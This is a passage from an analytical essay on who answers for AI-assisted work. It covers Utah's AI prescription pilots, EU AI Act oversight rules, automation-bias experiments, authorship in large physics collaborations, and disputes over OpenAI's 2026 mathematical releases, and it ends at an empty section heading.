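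Utah has since approved other pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one by Nolla Health for new acne cream prescriptions. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review its decisions daily. After that, a doctor will check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, which limits the harm it can do. Sara Gerke told the publication that a state can waive only its own laws, so it remains unclear whether such a system needs federal approval as a medical device.

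The draft *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and leaves harmed patients free to sue it. Someone will therefore still be liable when no doctor signs, but the patient loses a particular doctor who looked at the request and can explain the decision. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license" (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Doctronic would lose a pilot programme rather than the career a doctor can lose along with a licence.

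### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

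These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report (2026)). The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. A hospital that uses AI to read scans therefore has nearly two more years before the Act's oversight duties apply to it, though malpractice and medical device law apply in the meantime.

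The Act would have little effect on most research even if fully in force. It exempts AI systems made solely for scientific research and development, and its list of high-risk uses does not include writing a paper with a general chatbot.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

All these rules assume that a competent person who is responsible for the result will notice when the machine is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a 1999 experiment with students who flew a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and told them when to act, usually but not always correctly. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students with it responded to only 59% of the same events when it failed to alert them. When the computer recommended something that the instruments clearly contradicted, they followed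 the recommendation about 65% of the time.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, published in 2000, the same team told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of both kinds of error. This is the best experimental support for the idea that holding people responsible makes them check. It also suggests that they need to be responsible for accuracy in particular, whereas a researcher whose department mainly counts papers is accountable for how much they publish.

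The result may not carry over to professionals. In a similar experiment with 25 airline pilots, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often. Perhaps professionals who routinely sign off on work already feel accountable, so a reminder adds little. Careful pilots may also both check more and say that they feel accountable.

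*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and sorted each into a standard category of cancer risk. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that was supposedly from AI, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

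| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced group erred on more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. That group had only five people, and all the participants knew that they were in a study and not treating patients. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would also be far worse than current ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often AI will mislead radiologists today, but better evidence of how they respond when it does.

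Trials with language models have had similar results. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran one in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The AI Act and most universities rely on training in AI as a remedy, but a substantial gap remained in this trial despite the training. The trial had no untrained group, though, so the gap might have been larger without training. Because the researchers planted the errors, a better model would not have changed the result.

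Doctors can also gain from AI advice. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases that required treatment decisions, and those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. But GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. The doctors may have caught some of the model's mistakes and introduced others of their own, but the result gives little support for human review as a safeguard.

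At 15 clinics in Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, had a language model check clinicians' work for errors instead of having clinicians check the model's. The clinicians still made the decisions. Across nearly 40,000 visits in 2025, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, as judged by independent doctors. The clinicians had thought about the patient before the model commented, so they could compare its advice with their own thinking. A chemist who planned a statistical analysis before asking an agent to run it could similarly compare the agent's work with the plan.

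### What happens when the volume rises

Human checking also gets weaker as there is more to check. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 analyses a month, 5 of them contain a serious error, and the head of the laboratory catches 80% of the errors, so one bad analysis gets through each month. The laboratory then starts using AI agents and produces 1,000 analyses a month.

| Analyses a month | With a serious error | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
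|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 40% | 3 |

The second row assumes that the reviewer still catches the same share of errors with ten times the work. The third is more realistic, because a reviewer with the same working hours has a tenth of the time for each analysis. If a share *e* of *N* analyses contain errors and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, *Ne*(1 − *c*) errors get through. To keep missed errors at one a month after a tenfold rise in *N*, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of the errors.

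In the last row, the AI makes a tenth as many errors per analysis, but three times as many get through as at the start because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. A lower catch rate is plausible even if the reviewer has enough time. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has checked hundreds of correct analyses in a row will likewise find it hard to keep looking carefully.

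The last row also shows an improvement, since the share of wrong analyses among those leaving the laboratory fell from 1% to 0.3%. That helps someone who relies on a single analysis, but whoever has to clean up the literature has more errors to correct. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, hopes AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News. Those doctors could likewise have a lower error rate but more errors in total.

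### Who gets blamed

People still blame the human who signed. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. When the radiologist had used no AI, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% sided with the patient. Results were similar in a second case, about lung cancer.

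Using AI therefore exposed the radiologist to more blame but gave no reliable protection. That gives radiologists a reason to go along with whatever the AI flags, including its false alarms, instead of checking independently. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to reduce the blame. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages may not match actual verdicts.

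The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame went to the pilots, and less to a system that had left them with little to do until the autopilot switched off.

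One objection to Elish's idea is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Elish's idea fits this division of blame, but the driver had also failed to do the job.

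A person can fairly be held responsible for an error if they had the time, the information and the authority to stop it. Gillum had all three, so he was not a crumple zone, even if his seal was convenient for everyone else on the project. The Missouri court also noted that engineers accept this responsibility in exchange for the right to practise, and are paid for it. A junior researcher whose supervisor tells them to approve 200 agent-written analyses by Friday lacks the time and probably the authority to stop an error, so their signature would mostly protect the supervisor.

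Ben Green made a broader criticism in his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government, such as those used in bail or benefits decisions. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that this makes the policies harmful as well as useless, because promising human oversight helps agencies justify using a flawed algorithm and shifts the blame for its failures to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable for the job and that the proposed oversight works in tests, and then to put the case to the public.

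One reply is that how well someone oversees a machine depends on the person and the working conditions. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and the clinicians in Nairobi made better decisions with AI than without it. Another reply is that a poor check may be better than none. If a reviewer catches 40% of the errors, dropping the review lets those through too. Green could accept both points, since he objects to relying on untested oversight. The second reply also fails if having a reviewer makes everyone else less careful, as may have happened at the Hyatt, where the fabricator and the architects left the joints to the engineers.

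Utah's pilots come close to what Green wanted in requiring the company to report how often doctors and the AI agree before it can drop the doctors' approval. They fall short because the medical board learned about the first pilot only after it had begun.

### What science could borrow

Scientists don't need a licence to publish, so no board can revoke one. Their claims usually can't be checked against a fixed standard either. An engineer can calculate whether a joint meets the building code, whereas a new result about a protein is worth publishing because nobody knew the answer. Scientists also often have no identifiable client. The hotel's owner was entitled to a safe building and had the money and motive to complain, but a paper's readers are scattered, and most of them will never find out if it was wrong.

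In the few areas of science that have both a regulator and a standard, sign-off is much more like sign-off in engineering. When a US company tests the safety of a new drug on animals, federal rules on good laboratory practice require a single study director to be responsible for the study's conduct, analysis and report. A quality assurance unit that is independent of the study inspects the work. One person can take on this responsibility because the rules define in advance what a proper study involves. Exploratory research rarely has such a protocol, and writing one for every project would rule out much of what makes it useful.

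Responsible charge could carry over more widely, because it concerns how people work and does not depend on already knowing the right answer. It would require a chemist who hands an analysis to an AI agent to choose the method, set the rules for excluding data before the agent starts, and follow the work as it proceeds. A chemist who did so would probably have noticed the agent throwing out a third of the measurements. North Carolina's version requires the signer to be able to reproduce the output without AI, so a chemist who could not do the statistics could not sign. Journals could hardly apply that rule to everything, since many co-authors could not meet it even for papers written without AI.

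Under Missouri's statute, an engineer who seals a document takes responsibility for the whole project unless they attach a signed statement that specifies which documents the seal covers and disclaims the rest. Author contribution statements in papers are similar, but they don't normally make anyone responsible for the parts that nobody claims. If each author were responsible by default for everything they had not expressly disclaimed, readers could see which parts of a paper no author would vouch for.

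Laboratories could also measure how well their reviewers catch errors. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A laboratory that relies on AI agents could do the same by planting known errors in some of the agents' output, such as a misplaced decimal point or an unexplained exclusion, and removing them before publication. If the reviewer found 8 of 20 planted errors, the laboratory would have a rough estimate of its catch rate, though only for the kinds of error it had planted.

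## Responsibility in papers with thousands of authors

Particle physicists put everyone's name on a paper, whereas an engineer's seal puts one name on a building that hundreds of people worked on. In May 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, precise to within 0.25%. The names of the paper's 5,154 authors filled most of its 33 pages, leaving nine for the experiment and its data, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015). Both teams listed everyone because they saw no fair way to divide the credit. A 2021 paper about SARS-CoV-2 vaccines has since taken the record, as Horizons' *A new world record for participating authors* reports.

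Few if any of the 5,154 authors could have explained the whole measurement, and journals were accepting such papers long before language models could write one. Some philosophers have cited this precedent to argue against the rule that AI systems can't be authors because they can't take responsibility.

In *Hyperauthorship* (2001), the information scientist Blaise Cronin coined that term for listing very large numbers of authors on a paper. Cronin thought large collaborations were challenging the "standard model" of authorship, the classical assumptions about what authors do and what they owe. The abuses Cronin cited came from biomedicine, where papers listed some people only as an honour, which made it hard to know whom to credit or blame.

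### How a collaboration approves a paper

A physics collaboration reviews its own papers before any journal sees them. Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020), in *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication Process*, describe the steps at ATLAS:

1. A small analysis team proposes a study. The collaboration approves its goals and sets up an editorial board to review it.
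2. The team writes a draft and supporting documents. The board reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing.
3. The draft goes to the whole collaboration, and a meeting discusses the comments.
4. A revised draft goes round again, and another meeting closes the text.
5. The chair of the publication committee signs off. The spokesperson, who heads the collaboration, then makes a final review and signs off in person or through a delegate.
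6. ATLAS submits the paper in the name of all its members, and the team and the board help to answer the journal's referees.

CMS has a similar process. After the analysts present their work to colleagues, a committee, typically of three people, takes over the review. The analysts later give an approval talk, announced two weeks ahead, and CMS freezes the documentation so that members can read it before the talk. Every member has "the right and duty" to contribute to each paper, but CMS admits that not everyone will look at everything, and in practice it shares out the reading. One group at CERN receives a draft every four to six weeks, and two volunteers collect their colleagues' comments, according to CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*.

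Being listed as an author on one of these papers is poor evidence that someone read it. Physicists start signing CMS papers a year after they join and stop a year after they leave, so someone who left eleven months ago can be an author of an analysis they never saw. ATLAS (2020) defended listing everyone by pointing to all the work behind each result, including building and calibrating the detector, writing the software and simulating collisions. The ATLAS collaboration records who carried out each analysis, but in internal notes that only members can read.

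An outsider with a question would have to go through the collaboration. Araque Espinosa and colleagues call the spokesperson "ultimately responsible for the scientific quality" of its results. This responsibility comes with the position. The spokesperson is expected to know who can rewrite the calibration code and to have made sure that the reviews took place, but not to be able to rewrite the code personally.

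### Contributors instead of authors

In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that guarantors answer for whole papers. They also wanted to replace authorship with a list of each paper's contributors and what each had done. Cronin called this change the "radical model".

Journals adopted contributor lists but still name authors. Many now use CRediT, a standard set of 14 roles such as "software" and "formal analysis". CRediT describes what people did but doesn't determine who counts as an author, as Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*. They also explain that the full reform, replacing authors with contributors, stalled because hiring and promotion committees have no reliable way to credit contributions, so anyone listed only as a contributor would lose out.

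A list of roles helps readers find the right person to ask, but that person may not know the answer. For example, a chemist whose AI agent ran the statistics would probably be listed under "formal analysis" but might not be able to explain them.

Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, argue that a guarantor works for a small group but not for a large collaboration, because people collaborate to get expertise they lack. The project leader usually can't verify a specialist's work, and checking everything would take too much effort for collaboration to be worthwhile. Helgesson and Eriksson would hold co-authors responsible for misconduct only if they took part in it, encouraged it, or suspected it and did nothing. Under that test, a colleague who noticed that a third of a chemist's measurements had vanished and kept quiet would share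 the blame.

Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams*, are more favourable to guarantors. They compared guilty authors with their innocent colleagues on 184 papers from 80 US misconduct cases in biomedicine. The guilty author was the first author 65% of the time, compared with 8% for innocent colleagues. They conclude that journals could make first authors accountable in advance without punishing many bystanders. But that rule would have picked the wrong person for about a third of the papers. The largest team in their sample had only 18 authors, and the rule wouldn't help at CERN, where ATLAS lists its authors alphabetically.

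### Who answered for the faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011 OPERA, a collaboration of about 160 physicists from 13 countries, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Nautilus' *The data that threatened to break physics* reports that the particles travelled 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy and arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. They therefore appeared to be about 25 parts in a million too fast. The team put the chance of a statistical fluke at one in a billion. That figure does not account for an unnoticed fault, which can shift every measurement the same way however many the team collects.

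Not every OPERA member signed the preprint. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and did not sign, wanted more checks before OPERA sent the paper to a journal. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she told Physics World. Laura Patrizii, who led the Bologna group, did sign, and said the dissenters did not suspect anyone of hiding a mistake.

Hagner's caution was justified. OPERA reported two possible faults in February 2012 and confirmed them at the end of March. Someone had attached an optical fibre badly, and a clock was running slightly too fast. According to EPFL, correcting for both made the effect disappear, and OPERA first acknowledged the faults after a press report.

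The leaders of OPERA's member groups held a vote of no confidence on 29 March, according to Cold Facts' *Leaders of faster-than-light experiment step down* (2012). Gizmodo's *Two leaders of faster than light neutrino team resign* reports 16 of 29 votes against the leadership. That is 55%, short of the 67% that a formal motion required, according to Physics World. The spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned anyway.

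The two leaders paid for the mistake with their posts, while the explanation came from physicists who could inspect the equipment. The other authors had a share in the embarrassment. It would be too simple to call the resignations a penalty for a loose cable, though. An unnamed member complained about how the two had handled the affair, and Autiero felt that old tensions within OPERA had become impossible to resolve, according to Commissariat (2012), in *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?*

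OPERA had said from the start that it would keep looking for errors, and it found them within about six months. Probably no single member understood the whole experiment, but OPERA had the people it needed, who understood the timing system.

### The argument that nobody can answer for the whole

Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Quill Kukla argued in 2014 that some research, which they called "radically collaborative", is so widely distributed that nobody may be able to answer for all of it. The difficulty comes both from the amount of specialist knowledge involved and from each group's judgements about how much evidence is enough. Suppose twenty hospitals contribute scans to a study. One counts doubtful shadows as tumours to avoid missing a cancer, and another ignores them to avoid needless surgery. Both policies are reasonable, but the study reports a single cancer rate, and perhaps nobody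 can say how the twenty policies combined to produce it.

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Levy (2024) turned this into an argument about AI. Levy takes the responsibility that COPE requires of authors to mean being able to answer for a paper, and agrees that AI systems can't. But many human co-authors can't either, and nobody can answer for some papers in sciences that rely on computer models, because the models have grown over the years in ways no one can now reconstruct. Journals still list these people as authors, so the inability to answer for a paper cannot by itself be a reason to deny AI authorship.

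This is an argument from consistency. It does not establish that an AI system should be an author, only that COPE's reason would exclude far more people than COPE intends. Levy sees three ways to restore consistency:

| Rule | Human co-authors | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Drop accountability and require only a substantial intellectual contribution | Stay | May already qualify |
| Require each author to answer for the whole paper | Many lose authorship, perhaps for a lesser status, and some papers have no author | Excluded |
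| Require each author to answer for their own contribution | Nearly all stay | Excluded |

According to The Ethics Blog, Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that the ICMJE's fourth criterion already amounts to the third rule plus a duty to help get suspected problems elsewhere in the paper investigated. Levy had objected that a duty to get questions investigated demands too little, since a research coordinator who had no part in the study could perform it. That objection seems weak, because the coordinator would still fail the ICMJE's first criterion, which requires a substantial contribution to the research.

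Pär Segerdahl, who edits The Ethics Blog, doubts that an AI system can make an intellectual contribution, because researchers must be able to assess their own ideas critically and defend or change them. This argument is less convincing, because AI agents can check and revise their work, even if they often judge it too leniently, and a good idea improves a paper whether or not its source can defend it.

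Levy's evidence may also bear more on credit than on responsibility. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five functions of authorship, including allocating credit and supporting accountability. The list of 5,154 names mainly allocates credit. ATLAS and CMS handle accountability through editorial boards, review committees and a spokesperson, and Levy's argument gives no reason to think they could do without these.

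### How far the precedent covers AI

Levy is right that no author of a large collaboration's paper may understand every part of it, but each part may still have an author who understands it. If a paper has ten parts and ten authors, each of whom understands only their own part, nobody can answer for the whole, but a reader who writes to all ten can get an answer about every part. If an AI agent replaces one author and nobody studies what it did, the reader can get answers about only nine parts. The paper by the chemist whose agent threw out a third of the measurements also has a part nobody can answer for, even though the chemist had only two colleagues on it.

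*When disclosure rules are not enough* takes up Levy's third rule for this reason. Under that rule, someone must be able to understand and defend each claim that a model's output shaped, but they need not be able to produce the output from scratch. The chemist could therefore use statistics that an agent had written, if the chemist had tested them and could explain why they suited the data.

Human collaborations sometimes fail this standard too. A physicist who wrote a piece of calibration code fifteen years ago may have retired, leaving colleagues who run it but don't know why it contains a particular correction. An AI agent might do better here, because a laboratory can log everything the agent does and rerun it with different settings. For inherited code, the precedent therefore does count in AI's favour. But scientists tolerate such gaps because they are hard to avoid, and that doesn't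 justify creating new ones.

People in a collaboration also have something to lose. CMS describes heated discussions in which colleagues criticise each other's analyses, and suggests this is because they expect papers bearing their names to be watertight. With thousands of authors, each person's share of the blame is small and leaving the reading to others is tempting, which may be one reason CMS assigns it. But a collaboration will publish from the same detector for decades, so a bad paper damages the next one. Neither an AI agent nor a second agent reviewing its work has such a stake in the result.

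Members of a collaboration can also object in public. When Hagner's name was missing from OPERA's preprint, other physicists could see that someone with inside knowledge had doubts. An AI agent may express doubts in its working, but readers learn of them only if the person running it passes them on.

*Authorship without writing* draws a more favorable comparison, likening someone who uses a language model under certain conditions to a senior author who guides a project and vouches for it without writing any of it. The comparison holds for directing the work. It is weaker when something goes wrong, because a senior author can ask the student who did the analysis what happened, and the student will remember at least some of it and has reason to care about the answer.

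ATLAS also has many more people available to check its work. It sends each draft to its thousands of members twice, while researchers often turn to AI because they have few colleagues and little time. A small laboratory could still adopt part of the ATLAS procedure, for example by freezing an agent's code and data two weeks before submission and asking somebody outside the project to question the researcher about them.

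When OpenAI published a result on one of Paul Erdős's geometry problems in May 2026, it listed only "OpenAI" as the author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) compared this to ATLAS's paper announcing the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" in its author line. But ATLAS named nearly three thousand people at the end of its paper, and the post argued that OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model and name a corresponding author. Even a complete list would consist largely of people who built the model, and building it would not enable them to explain the proof.

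## Mathematical results published by AI companies

The mathematical proofs that AI companies released in 2026 are the clearest cases of people publishing science they did not do. OpenAI published most of them and promised less about their correctness as the releases grew.

### A proof signed by a company

OpenAI's May paper, which lists only the company as its author, answered Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. An unreleased model found arrangements with more pairs than this, by a factor of a fixed power of *n*, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon worked out an explicit value for that power.

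When Computational Complexity named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. His objection is reasonable as a point about credit, since many other people built the model, but a reader with a question about the proof would most want to reach the few who checked it.

Mathematicians trusted the proof largely because people outside OpenAI had examined it. Shein (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that, according to OpenAI, external mathematicians had reviewed the result. Nine mathematicians also signed a companion paper. One mathematician quoted in MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* would have recommended that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, accept the paper if a human had written it.

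OpenAI already had reason not to rely on its own judgement. In February it ran an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". At least five of the attempts were probably right, but one that the company had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

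### Responsibility for correctness, credit to the system

In early August, OpenAI released ten more results, on subjects from sphere packing to cryptography. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of computing at list prices. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to the company's system but states that "we take responsibility for their correctness". It adds that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work.

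Under the ICMJE's and ACM's rules, an author must both contribute to the work and accept responsibility for it. OpenAI's ten papers have no author by those rules, because the system that made the contribution can't take responsibility, and the company, which did take responsibility, disclaimed the arguments. The mathematician Michael Harris pointed out in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of the papers with ACM.

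Journals have a practical reason to give credit and responsibility to the same person. If a chemist earned a promotion from a paper while a technician took the blame for its errors, the chemist would have little incentive to check it. For this reason, a reader of Harris's post argued that whoever gets credit for a publication's strengths should also take the blame for its flaws.

A mathematician who helped write the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics, told Harris that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI to claim all the responsibility and none of the credit. But crediting the model also benefited OpenAI, which was about to sell it. The company therefore had something to lose from a false proof, but also a motive to make the results sound as new as possible.

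In OpenAI's defence, employees would have misled readers about where the ideas came from if they had claimed authorship of proofs they had not found. The statement also gave readers someone to hold to account if a proof failed. But the statement covered only correctness, which was the easiest thing to promise because Lean had checked all ten arguments. OpenAI did not promise to explain the proofs to anyone who asked, or to make sure the proofs credited earlier work.

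### Correct proofs with missing citations

Within days, mathematicians complained that two of the most exciting August results used recent ideas without citing them properly. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. The paper presented it as original. The other result showed that some groups (a type of algebraic structure) can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had said in its announcement that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade.

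Miller said the company was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, was less critical of OpenAI's mathematicians. He thought they had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and blamed a "big PR machine" trying to sound impressive. OpenAI put its name to the work of both the mathematicians and the publicists.

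OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for correctness and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It said it would make small updates to the paper that week, and it reworded the claim about a decade without progress. These corrections were quick, and a mathematician who had overlooked an old paper would normally do much the same. But taking responsibility for correctness did not address the complaint, since nobody had said that the proofs were wrong, and checking a proof in Lean does not show whether its steps are original.

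The charge of misconduct is harder to support than the charge of poor citation. The US federal test for misconduct, which requires at least recklessness, doesn't apply to OpenAI's own research but is a useful guide. The model may have reproduced Miller's argument from its training data or arrived at it independently, and the staff may not have recognised it. Missing citations in two papers are stronger evidence of carelessness than of intent. Recklessness is more plausible than intent, because a company that trains a model on the mathematical literature knows that the model may reuse it. Miller lost credit whether or not OpenAI was reckless, and a literature search could have prevented that.

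### Navier–Stokes and the origin of the ideas

The next dispute concerned unpublished work, which nobody could have cited. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents worked together to prove that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours, and a Lean proof took another 17. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

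People contributed more to this result than the company's name on the paper suggests. Employees assigned different forms of the problem to different groups of agents and passed useful ideas between them. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, one of them, Dan Roberts, compared this job to a bumble bee's. Some of these employees might qualify as authors under ordinary rules. The paper also cited Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose strategy it closely followed, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026).

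Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on a related problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI heard of their progress and then used the same method on the full problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI agreed that a rumour had prompted its effort but denied seeing or using their work.

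The two had also been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. But he wrote that he was "not accusing anyone of anything", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. In its announcement on the Tuesday, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. By Wednesday evening, it had told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system.

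The second statement may well be right, perhaps because someone had checked in the meantime, but outsiders have no way to tell. If a professor were accused of taking ideas from a colleague's unpublished draft, the university could search the professor's emails and interview witnesses. In this case, OpenAI itself holds the relevant records, and no outside body has a duty to examine them.

### What mathematicians asked for, and what OpenAI did

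On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't publish the proofs. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead. The nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) are unpaid and include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public. AGMAI states on its website that a company remains responsible for its own decisions even if it takes the group's advice.

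*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which AGMAI published on 29 September 2026 after asking mathematicians for their views and receiving more than 600 replies, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If companies do so anyway, it says that a mathematician who fully understands a resulting proof should publish it in the usual way, by submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company may release it but must help pay for people to work it out.

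A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice. OpenAI followed some of the advice, judging by that announcement and by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's analysis, *On mass-produced math* (2026).

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, with protocols for revisions and citations |
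| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Search for and cite earlier related ideas | A promise to improve citations in future releases |
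| Fund efforts to understand the results, with independent nonprofits choosing which | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI signed the October announcement as a company, but did not repeat its August sentence about taking responsibility for correctness. According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI warned in a file accompanying the manuscripts that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. The warning was honest, and OpenAI withdrew or repaired faulty papers within days, but the company left other people to find many of the errors. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) observed that the burden of checking was falling on everyone except the company.

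Some of these papers take much more work to check than others. One 199-page manuscript proves a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous question about prime numbers. It has a Lean proof that outsiders have replicated, and the formal statement is nine lines long, so a specialist can quickly see what the computer checked. Another manuscript shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A reader who wants to rely on it has to check all three papers, and none of them has a named author to ask.

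Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. It isn't clear, then, how much an author could have explained.

### A result that nobody at the company noticed

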